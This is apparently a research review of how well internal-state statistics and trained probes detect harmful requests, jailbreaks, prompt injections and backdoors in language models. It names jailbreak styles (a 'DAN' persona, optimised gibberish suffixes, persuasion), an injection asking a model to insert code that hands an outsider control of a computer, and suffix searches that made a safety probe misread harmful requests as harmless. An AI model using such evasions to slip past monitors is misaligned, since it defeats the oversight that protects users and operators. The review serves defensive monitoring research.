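Variance would detect harmful requests better if they shifted hidden states along one of the directions in which hidden states vary most, because those directions account for most of the variance. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured whether harmful requests do this in 12 small models from four families. Each family had a base model, an instruction-tuned model and an "abliterated" model, in which the direction that mediates refusal had been removed.

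For each model, Llorente-Saguer estimated a harm direction from 100 harmful prompts (AdvBench) and 100 harmless ones (Alpaca), and found the main axis along which the harmless prompts varied. The angle between the harm direction and this axis averaged 82°. Unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular in spaces with around a thousand dimensions, and the harm direction was on average 88° from a random one. A shift at 82° to the main axis has only about 2% of its squared length along that axis (cos² 82° ≈ 0.02).

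The table shows how well different scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, including prompts from harmful and harmless datasets not used for fitting. The averages for the random direction and the angle are calculated from the paper's results for individual models.

| Score | Average AUROC | Range across models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projection on an optimised harm direction | 0.982 | 0.970–0.991 |
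| Projection on the difference between averages | 0.975 | 0.958–0.989 |
| Projection on the main axis of harmless variation | 0.665 | 0.567–0.760 |
| Projection on a random direction | 0.641 | 0.542–0.741 |
| Angle from the average harmless prompt | 0.607 | 0.511–0.770 |

The main axis was barely better than a random direction. The last three scores, though modest, are still somewhat inflated by a correction that reverses any AUROC below 0.5. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the main axis caught less than 5% of harmful prompts in every model, whereas the optimised direction caught 80% on average.

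These results show that the largest source of ordinary variation carries little information about harm. A variance score would give heavy weight to that variation and little to the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The results don't test variance directly, though, because variance combines all directions and ignores the sign of a shift.

Removing instruction-tuned models' ability to refuse (abliteration) lowered the optimised direction's AUROC by at most 0.007, and the direction also worked in base models. The signal therefore seems to come from how models represent the text rather than from the start of a refusal.

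Prompt length may explain some of the separation, though. The main analysis combines a prompt's tokens by taking the largest value of each entry, which tends to be higher in longer prompts. If each entry followed an independent standard normal distribution at every token, its maximum would average 1.54 over 10 tokens and 1.87 over 20. In a vector of 1,024 entries, that increase would shift the vector by more than 10 units, which a fitted direction could easily detect. Real tokens are not independent, so the effect may be smaller. It also can't explain all of the separation, since the AUROC was even higher, at 0.993, when Llorente-Saguer used only the last token of chat-formatted prompts in the four instruction-tuned models.

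The harm direction depends on how researchers read the hidden states. In those four models, taking the maximum over tokens and reading only the last token gave directions about 73° apart, although both separated the prompts well. Llorente-Saguer concludes that such a direction is a product of the measurement procedure and not necessarily the feature the model uses.

Removing the fitted direction and fitting a new one lowered the average AUROC to 0.598 with the first procedure and 0.780 with the second. Shah and colleagues found a much smaller loss, but they tested their new probes on held-out data from the same small collection. A second direction that fits familiar data is easier to find than one that works on other datasets.

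### A tight cluster and a full stop

Harmful prompts can also look less scattered than harmless ones. An earlier study of six versions of two small Qwen models, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), measured the angle between each prompt's last hidden state and the main axis of variation among harmless prompts. The angles of 520 AdvBench prompts had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for harmless prompts. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 model, the variance of the angles was about 80 times smaller for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

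Variance across prompts can't be calculated for a single request, so the detector scores how far the request's angle lies from the harmless average in either direction. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 model, harmful prompts averaged 1.80 radians and harmless ones 1.18, a difference of 2.3 standard deviations of the harmless prompts. In the corresponding Qwen2.5 model, the difference was 2.4 standard deviations in the opposite direction. The detector responds to this displacement, and the tightness of the cluster only makes the displacement more consistent.

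AUROC for detecting harmful prompts was between 0.94 and 0.96 against Alpaca prompts and 1.000 against the hard negatives in XSTest. Llorente-Saguer suspected that the harmful prompts clustered tightly because of AdvBench's repetitive sentence structure.

The later study points to final punctuation as an even simpler explanation. In the data it used, every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, but only 0.1% of Alpaca prompts and no XSTest prompts had final punctuation. A classifier that checked only for final punctuation separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99. The later study therefore removed the punctuation, a step the earlier one doesn't mention. If the earlier study left it in, it was comparing the hidden states of full stops with those of words. The first full stop in a text often has massive activations with nearly constant values, which could also explain why the harmful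 angles were so similar.

A related score based on angles averaged only 0.607 with punctuation removed (see the table above). The later study also used more datasets and combined the tokens differently, so we can't attribute the entire drop to the full stop.

The closest thing to a test of variance is in the earlier study, which also measured the straight-line distance from the average harmless hidden state. This distance is the square root of the squared length in the calculation, after subtracting the average. It worked nearly as well as the angle in two of the six models. But harmful prompts were nearer than harmless ones in some layers and further away in others, and the same full stop could be responsible.

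### Unusual changes between layers

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, looked at how the hidden state changes from one layer to the next. Their detector, LCF, learns what is normal from 200 harmless prompts and needs no harmful examples. It works in four steps:

1. At the last token of the prompt, it subtracts each layer's hidden state from that of the next layer.
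2. It standardises every entry of the difference, using the mean and standard deviation from the harmless prompts, and calculates the length of the resulting vector. This gives one score per layer.
3. It standardises the layer scores and combines them into a single distance from the harmless average, allowing for correlations between layers.
4. It flags the prompt if the distance exceeds a threshold intended to flag 10% of harmless prompts.

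The second step closely resembles the squared-length detector in the calculation. It should therefore notice large disturbances that affect many entries but often miss a moderate shift in one direction. Combining layers can recover some of the lost signal. The AUROCs fit this expectation fairly well:

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
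| Persona without rules ("DAN") | 0.927 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Optimised gibberish suffix | 0.864 | 0.912 | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| Softer role-play | 0.896 | 0.968 | 0.923 | 0.979 |
| Harmful request without a jailbreak | 0.647 | 0.805 | 0.842 | 0.937 |
| Same plain requests, trained detector | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.981 |

LCF detected strange framing better than harmful content. The trained detector, LLMScan, did far better on the plain requests in the smaller models, so LCF captured only part of the available information. The comparison is imperfect because LLMScan also skips layers to measure how the output changes and replaces tokens to measure how attention changes, and it is trained on labelled examples of each kind of prompt.

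The layers where the signal appears support the same reading. The gibberish suffixes and the "DAN" persona caused their largest deviations in the first few layers, while plain harmful requests caused theirs in the middle layers. Min and colleagues attribute the early deviations to unusual token patterns.

On the largest model, LCF flagged 92% of plain harmful requests, which is impressive for a method that uses no harmful examples. But it also flagged 22% of harmless prompts, more than twice the intended rate. On Llama-3-8B, it flagged 27% of plain harmful requests and 13% of harmless prompts.

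The prompt-injection tests show most clearly that LCF doesn't measure harm. In one example, Min and colleagues added a harmless instruction to a programming question, asking Llama-3-8B to reply in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The score was 16.47, far above the threshold of 5.57. When they instead asked it to insert code that gives an outsider control of the computer, the score was 3.65, lower than the 4.24 for the original question. The malicious code still fit a conversation about code, whereas the cipher was a sudden change of task.

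Prompt length doesn't explain the injection results, because longer injections tended to raise the score less. But the detector depends heavily on its harmless examples. Min and colleagues found that general instructions were not a suitable reference for emails or programming questions. LCF is best understood as detecting unfamiliar processing, so it will flag harmful requests only when they are also unusual.

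Min and colleagues also compared 16 possible signals for detecting backdoors in Llama-3-8B, including attention entropy and the length of hidden states. The change between layers separated the groups best on average. This is weak evidence against the simpler statistics, although a backdoor trigger differs from a harmful request.

### Active neurons and active experts

The highest accuracies come from trained classifiers. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Hidden State Forensics, which measures how strongly neurons in selected layers respond and how many become active, then trains a small classifier on these features. The abstract reports accuracies above 95% in most scenarios. The averages were 97.43% for jailbreaks, 91.96% for backdoors and 82.69% for hallucinations (false or invented statements).

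The number of active neurons is related to the variance across a vector's entries. Suppose the entries follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and a neuron counts as active above 0.2, the threshold in one of the study's experiments. Raising the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2 then increases the share of active neurons from 2.3% to 15.9%. When Zhou and colleagues compared 100 normal and 100 attack queries on Llama 2, the count rose sharply in a few layers and stayed about the same in many others.

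This suggests that some layers could also show a difference in variance. But the headline accuracies come from a classifier that combines several features, learns from labelled attacks and uses layers chosen because they distinguish those attacks, so they don't show how well the count would work alone. Many attacks also differ from normal queries in more than intent. The study's example pairs a request for a tutorial on making a website with one for a tutorial on making a bomb, but only the bomb request has an adversarial suffix. A fairer comparison would add a similar suffix to the harmless request.

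Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, measured a different kind of concentration in Mixtral 8x7B. Each layer of this model has eight feed-forward networks, or "experts", and a router selects two of them for every token. If pᵢ is the share of selections that go to expert i, the effective number of experts is

E = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The exponent is the Shannon entropy of the router's choices. E is 8 if the router uses all the experts equally, and lower if it uses some more than others.

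Averaged over all 32 layers, the effective number was 6.739 for harmless prompts and 6.874 for harmful ones, a difference of only 2%, or 0.02 nats of entropy. The difference was somewhat larger in the last eight layers (6.798 for harmless prompts and 7.086 for harmful ones). The study, a student course project, used only ten prompts in each group and reports no significance test.

Another result suggests that even the direction of the difference is unreliable, so it is not much use for detecting a single request. Siddiky counted how many of the 256 combinations of layer and expert were needed to cover 80% of the router's choices. When prompts were counted individually, harmful ones were more spread out, averaging 154.3 combinations against 151.1 for harmless ones. When the choices were averaged over each group before counting, harmful prompts were slightly more concentrated, at 174 against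 176.

Siddiky also disabled five experts that were more active for harmless prompts, and the model refused 14 of 100 harmful requests, down from 24. In a second experiment, Siddiky disabled a different set, chosen by how strongly the router's parameters affected the model's loss, and refusals fell from 34 to 22. But the unmodified model's refusals differed by ten between the two runs, about as much as either intervention changed them. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that these experts matter for refusal, and they don't test whether the spread of the router's choices matters.

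### Scattered answers and hallucinations

Researchers have used spread more directly to detect hallucinations. INSIDE, a method from 2024, asks a model the same question several times and takes a hidden state from each answer. Its EigenScore measures how scattered these hidden states are, on the reasoning that a model that doesn't know the answer will give inconsistent ones. In simplified form, with λ₁ to λ_K as the eigenvalues of the K answers' covariance matrix, the score is

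EigenScore = (1/K) Σₖ log λₖ

Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. A small constant added to the matrix keeps the logarithms finite.

Unlike total variance, EigenScore depends on how many directions the answers spread into. Eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1 give a score of 0. Eigenvalues of 2.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have the same total variance but give a score of −2.71, because the answers differ almost entirely in one direction. LLM-Check, also from 2024, applies a similar calculation to the tokens within one answer, so it doesn't need repeated sampling.

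More recently, Min and colleagues tested their detector, LCF, with three models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. LCF barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones, with AUROCs of 0.475 to 0.580. But in the layers where the spread differed significantly, the variance of the layer scores across questions was 1.5 to 1.7 times as high for wrong answers. LCF is designed to detect consistent displacement, and the wrong answers were only more scattered.

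Even this difference would be hard to use for classifying individual answers. Suppose both groups had the same average and followed normal distributions, with 1.73 times the variance for wrong answers. The best detector using one layer would then score each answer by its distance from the average, and its AUROC would be (2/π) · arctan(√1.73), or 0.59. Several layers might do better if each contributed new information.

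Scatter among answers reflects how uncertain the model is about what to write, so a method that detects errors well could still be useless for detecting harmful intent. A model can be very certain how to answer a dangerous request. If it knows how to pick a common lock, it may give a burglar and a locked-out tenant the same correct instructions every time, so its answers will show little scatter. A model asked who won a village election in 1953 may invent a different name on each attempt, although the question is harmless.

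## Do trained probes detect harm or wording?

Trained probes detect both harm and wording. They can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly when the prompts are like those in their training data, but much of that accuracy comes from differences in vocabulary and sentence form between the usual collections of harmful and harmless prompts. Models also seem to represent harm beyond wording, and probes capture more of this when their harmless training examples closely resemble the harmful ones.

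### High accuracy before the model answers

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues trained small probes on the layers of several Llama and Qwen models. Each probe reads the hidden state of a prompt's last token, before the model has written anything. The researchers report accuracies of up to 99%.

The training data offers some protection against shortcuts. The harmful half is 1,000 prompts derived from explicit images. For the other half, the researchers had an AI model write 1,000 harmless descriptions of home scenes with a similar structure. In one example, both texts describe red-haired people having a good time in a living room, but the harmful one calls them "hot", and a probe could still learn a lot from single words like that.

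Liu and colleagues then combined five to eight layers into a detector called Sentinel. On three other collections of explicit or disguised prompts, it was 88% to 99.5% accurate across six models. On a more varied set of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, its AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78, compared with 0.84 for a classifier given only the text. Sentinel's accuracy on that set was still about 84% for every model. Accuracy can be high despite a low AUROC if one class is much larger than the other. For example, if 84% of the examples belong to one class, a detector that always picks that class is right 84% of the time.

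Sentinel flagged 91% of a collection of 5,000 jailbreaks, even though jailbreaks have little in common with captions of explicit images. But the collection contains only attacks, so this result doesn't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything except descriptions of homes would also do well. Sentinel must do more than that, because it was 97% accurate on a mixture of harmless conversations and multi-turn jailbreaks. However, the harmless and harmful conversations came from different datasets, so differences in style could have helped Sentinel tell them apart.

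The probes also became accurate suspiciously early. In Qwen3-4B, they did badly on the initial vectors but well after the first layer. The initial vector of the last token represents only that token, so no probe could use it to judge the rest of the prompt. Attention heads in the first layer can copy information from earlier tokens, and a rough average of the words' vectors is enough to detect alarming vocabulary. We would therefore expect a probe that detects only wording to improve sharply at this point. Performance became more stable in later layers, so deeper processing may add something.

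Liu and colleagues also disguised harmful requests, using methods such as role-play. Refusals fell by 41%, but the performance of probes in the middle layers fell by only 6%. The researchers conclude that many jailbreaks succeed because the model fails to act on a warning signal still present inside it. This is plausible, but the disguised text usually still contains the original request and its alarming words, so a word detector would be just as hard to fool.

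The researchers also attacked their own detector by searching for meaningless suffixes that would make harmful requests look harmless. The search always succeeded against a single-layer probe, after an average of 13 steps, but succeeded in at most 58% of cases against the full detector. The suffix leaves the request in place, so the probe must be responding to something else as well as harm. Liu and colleagues caution that separating the prompts does not show that a model understands malicious intent.

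### Harmfulness and refusal

A probe for harmful requests might only detect that the model is about to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by studying harmful requests that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered and harmless requests that they refused.

The researchers compared two positions in the input, the last token of the user's request and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it to mark the end of the user's turn. Leaving out these formatting tokens lowered Llama 3's refusal rate for harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

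At each position, they calculated the average hidden state μ of refused harmful requests and of answered harmless ones. They then scored a new hidden state h by which average it resembled more:

s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. At the end of the request, the hidden states of harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful average, and those of harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless average. At the end of the formatting, the pattern reversed, and the hidden states grouped by whether the model refused.

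Punctuation could have contributed to the first pattern. Zhao and colleagues took the harmful and harmless requests from different collections. If requests in one collection end in a full stop more often than those in another, the last token of a request would differ between the groups for a reason unrelated to harm.

Their intervention is better evidence, because punctuation can't easily explain it. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". They then added one of two directions to the hidden states of harmless requests. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the two averages at the end of the request, and the refusal direction is taken from the end of the formatting. If both directions just triggered refusals, both should have produced "No". The refusal direction mostly did, but the harmfulness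 direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests changed the answer to "No".

This experiment shows that a direction affects the model's judgment of harm, whereas a successful probe shows only a correlation. The direction might still partly represent wording, but one that represented only wording would be unlikely to change the answer in this way.

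Zhao and colleagues turned the score into a detector, Latent Guard, which averages s over all layers and flags a request if the average is positive. Latent Guard needs 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The table compares its accuracy with that of Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

| Prompts | Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Latent Guard | 100.0% | 78.5% | 91.6% |
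| | Llama Guard 3 | 84.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Harmful, but the model answered | Latent Guard | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 45.5% | 37.3% | 59.4% |
| Jailbreaks that use persuasion | Latent Guard | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% | 6.8% | 17.8% |

The harmless prompts come from XSTest and sound dangerous, so a simple word detector should have flagged many of them. Latent Guard flagged none for Llama 2 and about a fifth for Llama 3. It was worse at detecting harm, missing over 40% of the harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 had answered. Persuasion-based jailbreaks were also hard to detect. The researchers found that in some cases these moved the hidden state to the harmless side, whereas other jailbreaks often suppressed only the refusal signal.

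### A projection that rises with depth

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, followed a harm signal through all layers. They found a harm direction v for each layer using linear discriminant analysis:

v ∝ S⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

S describes how hidden states vary among prompts with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which those prompts differ a lot. Hidden-state variance across prompts is useful here as a measure of noise, not as a sign of harm. Correcting for it improved the results by only 0.5 to 0.8 points, on the scale described below, over the plain difference between averages.

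For each prompt, the researchers calculated the cosine between the last token's hidden state and v at every layer. The cosine began near zero for harmful prompts, rose steadily through the middle layers and ended at about 0.4 or more, while for harmless prompts it stayed flat or fluctuated. Their detector, HERALD, reduces this curve to seven numbers and passes them to a small classifier. The numbers include the curve's final value, its total rise and the layer at which it first becomes high.

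The table gives F1 scores averaged over eight test sets. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Here it is also averaged over both classes, so a perfect score is 100 and random guessing scores about 50 when the classes are equal in size.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
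| Learned directions, final value only | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Learned directions, all seven numbers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Using the curve's shape as well as its final value raises the score by only 1.5 to 1.9 points. If guessing scores 50, random directions achieve about three quarters of the learned directions' improvement over guessing. Mohammad and Bayazıt take the random directions' lower scores as confirmation that harm has a specific direction. The learned directions are clearly better, but most of the separation doesn't depend on them.

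The researchers chose each layer's direction to separate harmful from harmless prompts, so a rising curve means that the two groups become easier to separate. The curve would rise if the model gradually worked out the purpose of a request, but also if later layers represented the request's style more clearly.

Mohammad and Bayazıt trained both HERALD and a linear classifier on the embedding layer using WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts. On XSTest, which is designed to make vocabulary misleading, HERALD scored 90.8 to 95.8 and the linear classifier scored 87.9 to 91.8. If the embedding layer contains the initial vectors, before any attention, the linear classifier has no information about how the words relate to each other. With that much training data, vocabulary is apparently enough for a good score, so HERALD's result may not show that it detects more than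 alarming words.

### How little 77 out of 80 establishes

In a hackathon project, a team trained a logistic regression on the last layer of Phi-2. The probe correctly classified 77 of 80 prompts. It caught 38 of 40 malicious prompts and wrongly flagged one of 40 harmless ones. This high score needs caution because the test was small.

One false alarm in 40 is a rate of 2.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 13%. With two missed prompts, the interval for the miss rate runs from 0.6% to 17%. Even if the probe had raised no false alarms, the interval for the false alarm rate would still extend to 9%. More prompts of the same kind would narrow these intervals, but would not show whether future prompts will resemble those in the test, as the intervals assume.

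The team illustrated the task with a request to build a bomb and one to bake a cake. A short list of alarming words would also separate these two requests, and the team didn't report how well such a list would have done on the 80 prompts. They compared the probe with commercial chatbots, one of which complied with about 70% of malicious requests. This doesn't show that the probe recognises harm better, because a chatbot can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, as the experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest.

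### Unfamiliar prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes still work on prompts from a new source. They used seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and trained a classifier on the last layer's hidden state at the last token. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, with the range across the seven models.

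| Test prompts | Trained on BeaverTailsEval | Trained on ForbiddenQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same sources as in training | 99.2–100% | 98.8–99.4% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79.2–87.6% | 89.0–95.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 10.5–30.5% | 0.0–7.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |

The probes missed most of the unfamiliar harmful prompts, and using larger models didn't solve the problem. This is probably because the probes learned to distinguish questions from commands. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca contains many instructions. AdvBench prompts are mostly short instructions, so a probe that relied on this difference would label them harmless, like Alpaca's. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

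A probe with low accuracy may still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, because its alarm threshold may no longer fit. Suppose harmless prompts have an average score of 0, familiar harmful prompts average 6, and each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3 then catches 99.9% of the familiar harmful prompts. If unfamiliar harmful prompts average only 2, the same threshold catches 16% of them, yet the AUROC is still Φ(2/√2) = 0.92. Lowering the threshold would recover much of the performance.

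This may partly explain why Llorente-Saguer found that a harm direction worked well on new datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.982. That study measured how well the direction ranked prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold. The training data also differed. Llorente-Saguer used AdvBench and Alpaca, which both contain many instructions, so the difference between questions and commands would have been less useful for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones.

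A poor threshold can't explain everything, though. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. For example, the Gemma-3-27B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval flagged 20.8% of the harmless prompts and 16.5% of the harmful ones, so at that threshold it did worse than flagging prompts at random.

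Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which counts single words or short sequences of words and doesn't use the model's hidden states. On familiar data, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. A classifier can therefore be nearly perfect on such data without understanding the request. This doesn't prove that the probes use the same word counts, so the researchers also changed the prompts.

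### From bomb to bread

To separate harm from sentence form, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. A question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They trained the probes on the original harmful prompts and ordinary harmless ones, then tested them on the rewritten prompts.

For Gemma-3-4B and AdvBench, the probe's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 24.4% when the prompts were rewritten to be harmless. The correct answer for every rewritten prompt was "harmless", so the probe wrongly flagged about 76% of them. Across all combinations of models and datasets, this error rate ranged from 63% to 92%.

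The researchers then asked GPT-4o to change the sentence form of the harmless prompts without changing their meaning. The table shows the share of these rephrased prompts that the probes still flagged, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Model | Source of the prompts | Harm removed, same sentence form | Harm removed and rephrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
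| | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Accuracy after rephrasing ranged from 82.7% to 100%. The rephrasing was meant to preserve meaning, so the drop in false alarms must come mainly from the new wording. This is the study's best evidence that the probes respond to how a request is phrased.

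Some details weaken this evidence slightly. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, with "lauder clothes" given as a substitute for "launder money". Some of the rewritten prompts may therefore be nonsense, which rephrasing could have repaired. The experiment also lacks rephrased versions of the original harmful prompts. If the probes still flagged those, they would be combining information about harm and style, whereas if they missed them, style would explain nearly everything. In most cases, the probes classified 20% to 30% of the rewritten prompts as harmless, so replacing the harmful words had some effect.

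The probes also responded to vocabulary. They flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

Probing a different layer helped only a little. Wang and colleagues repeated the AdvBench test on three of the models, using probes trained on BeaverTailsEval at different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 23% at the first layer, 32% in the middle and 42% at the last. Yet first-layer probes had been 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data, even though the models had done little processing by that point.

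### Is narrow training data to blame?

These failures may come from the training examples rather than a lack of information inside the models. If all the harmful examples share a sentence form that the harmless ones lack, a probe can separate the two groups by detecting the form instead of the harm.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that a hidden state contains two numbers. The first is 1 if the request is harmful, and the second is 1 if it is a question. A probe trained only on harmful questions and harmless commands might give both numbers a weight of 1. Adding harmless questions to the training data would push the second number's weight towards 0.

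| Prompt | Score with both weights at 1 | Score after adding harmless questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful question | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless command | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful command | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless question | 1 | 0 |

The first probe cannot distinguish a harmful command from a harmless question, although the hidden state contains everything it needs. The second can.

Wang and colleagues provide some support for this view. When they asked the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones. The models could evidently recognise harm where the probes failed.

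But a model that can answer a question about harm may not have already computed the answer when it processed the request, because the question becomes part of the input and may cause extra processing. Zhao and colleagues help fill this gap. They took their harmfulness direction from ordinary requests and found that it changed the answer to a later question about harm. The direct questioning also used easy datasets, so it doesn't show how the models would have classified the prompts in XSTest or the prompts about bread.

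### Training with matched examples

If narrow data is the problem, probes trained on closely matched prompts should do better. Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, which many other studies use only for testing (*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts of ten types, such as words with two meanings, figurative language and historical events. It also has 200 harmful prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, the harmful counterpart of the question about a Python process asks how to kill a person.

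Tsatsos trained probes on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families. To keep the probes from relying on memorised vocabulary, each test used a type of prompt that had been left out of training, along with its harmful counterparts. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier. Because alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts, this gap is better evidence than 99% accuracy on unmatched data that the probes detect more than vocabulary.

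Even here, the probes have an advantage that has little to do with recognising harm. The text classifier has to learn which words matter from about 400 prompts, whereas a model's hidden states already reflect that "person" and "neighbour" have similar meanings. A probe can therefore learn that violence towards people is harmful and apply this to words that weren't in its training prompts. A classifier that averages the model's initial word vectors would be a fairer comparison, and the embedding classifier's score of about 90 on XSTest suggests that such a classifier could do well.

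Tsatsos also tested the probes on prompts from other sources, including 1,319 benign prompts from OR-Bench that sound harmful. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these. Their advantage over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. Training on XSTest, where harmful and benign prompts have matched vocabulary, therefore didn't stop the probes from flagging benign prompts that sound harmful in another dataset. XSTest is small, however, and larger matched datasets might work better.

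*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports a larger experiment on prompt injection in AI agents that read emails and files. In the usual test, the harmless examples come from other points in the same conversations as the injections. A classifier that used only seven numbers about position and text length reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test, almost as good as the probes.

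The researchers therefore added two kinds of matched examples. A "clean twin" is the same point in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also added attacks without the special formatting, so that formatting alone would no longer predict the label. The table shows the share of prompts flagged at the default threshold, taking the median across six models. The new applications were not in the probe's training data.

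| Prompts | Familiar applications, standard probe | Familiar applications, matched training | New applications, standard probe | New applications, matched training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean twins (harmless) | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes (harmless) | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks without special formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

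Part of the improvement came from a better classifier, but most of it came from the training data. The same classifier trained on the standard data still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications.

Matched training reduced false alarms on harmless instructions, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, from 90% to 33%. No probe had trained on instructions like these, so the probes learned something that carried over to a new kind of harmless text.

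Matched training also reduced false alarms in new applications, but the probes missed more attacks there, partly because their scores were lower overall and fewer attacks reached the default threshold. They still ranked attacks without special formatting above the clean twins more reliably than the standard probes did, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78. Matched training caught more of the formatted attacks in some models but not in others.

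Kale and Vishwanath also added the matched examples one kind at a time. Adding only twins reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but false alarms on look-alikes fell only from 96% to 89%. Adding only look-alikes reduced false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, and those on twins from 57% to 37%. Each kind mainly removed the shortcut it was designed for, so researchers have to anticipate the shortcuts a probe might use.

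These results support the view that narrow training data causes much of the problem, but matched examples are easier to build for prompt injection than for harmful requests. Researchers can remove an injection and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. The harm in a request is often spread through the whole sentence, so changing the harmful part also changes the topic. Even perfectly matched examples would not help a probe distinguish between two users who send the same text with different intentions.

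### Statistics that cannot be retrained

Attention entropy and hidden-state variance have fixed formulas, so matched examples can reveal their sensitivity to wording but can't be used to remove it. In the simplified case above, suppose harmful intent and question phrasing raise entropy by the same amount. A harmful command and a harmless question then have the same entropy, so no threshold can separate them. Training could fix this problem in a probe by changing one weight.

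Researchers can still choose a layer, a set of attention heads, a threshold and the direction that counts as suspicious. Matched prompts could improve those choices, especially if some heads respond to harm but not to sentence form. Researchers could also train a classifier on the entropies of all heads, weighting each head separately. That classifier could learn to cancel out some effects of wording, but it would be a trained probe with a more restricted input and would need the same varied training data.

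Researchers could also correct for known influences, such as length or final punctuation, by estimating how each feature affects the statistic and subtracting the expected effect. The experiments with twins and look-alikes suggest that such corrections would help only with the features researchers thought to include.

Unlike a trained probe, a fixed formula can't learn accidental features of a training set, but its result can still depend on wording. A probe may learn to rely on a final full stop if one group of training examples happens to have it more often. Variance can also respond to the full stop, because of massive activations. Prediction entropy needs no trained classifier either, yet its trend features gave mostly reversed results on JailbreakBench's harmless prompts.

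Trained probes may be easier than attention entropy to carry over to a new version of a model. Tsatsos applied probes from base models, unchanged, to later models built from them. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Researchers can recalculate attention entropy on the new model, but they may need new labelled examples to set its threshold and to determine whether high or low entropy indicates harm.

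Attention entropy and hidden-state variance might still pass the tests that probes failed, because either could be less sensitive to sentence form than a poorly trained probe. But none of the studies discussed here measured either statistic on pairs like the questions about bombs and bread, so there is no evidence yet that either is less sensitive.

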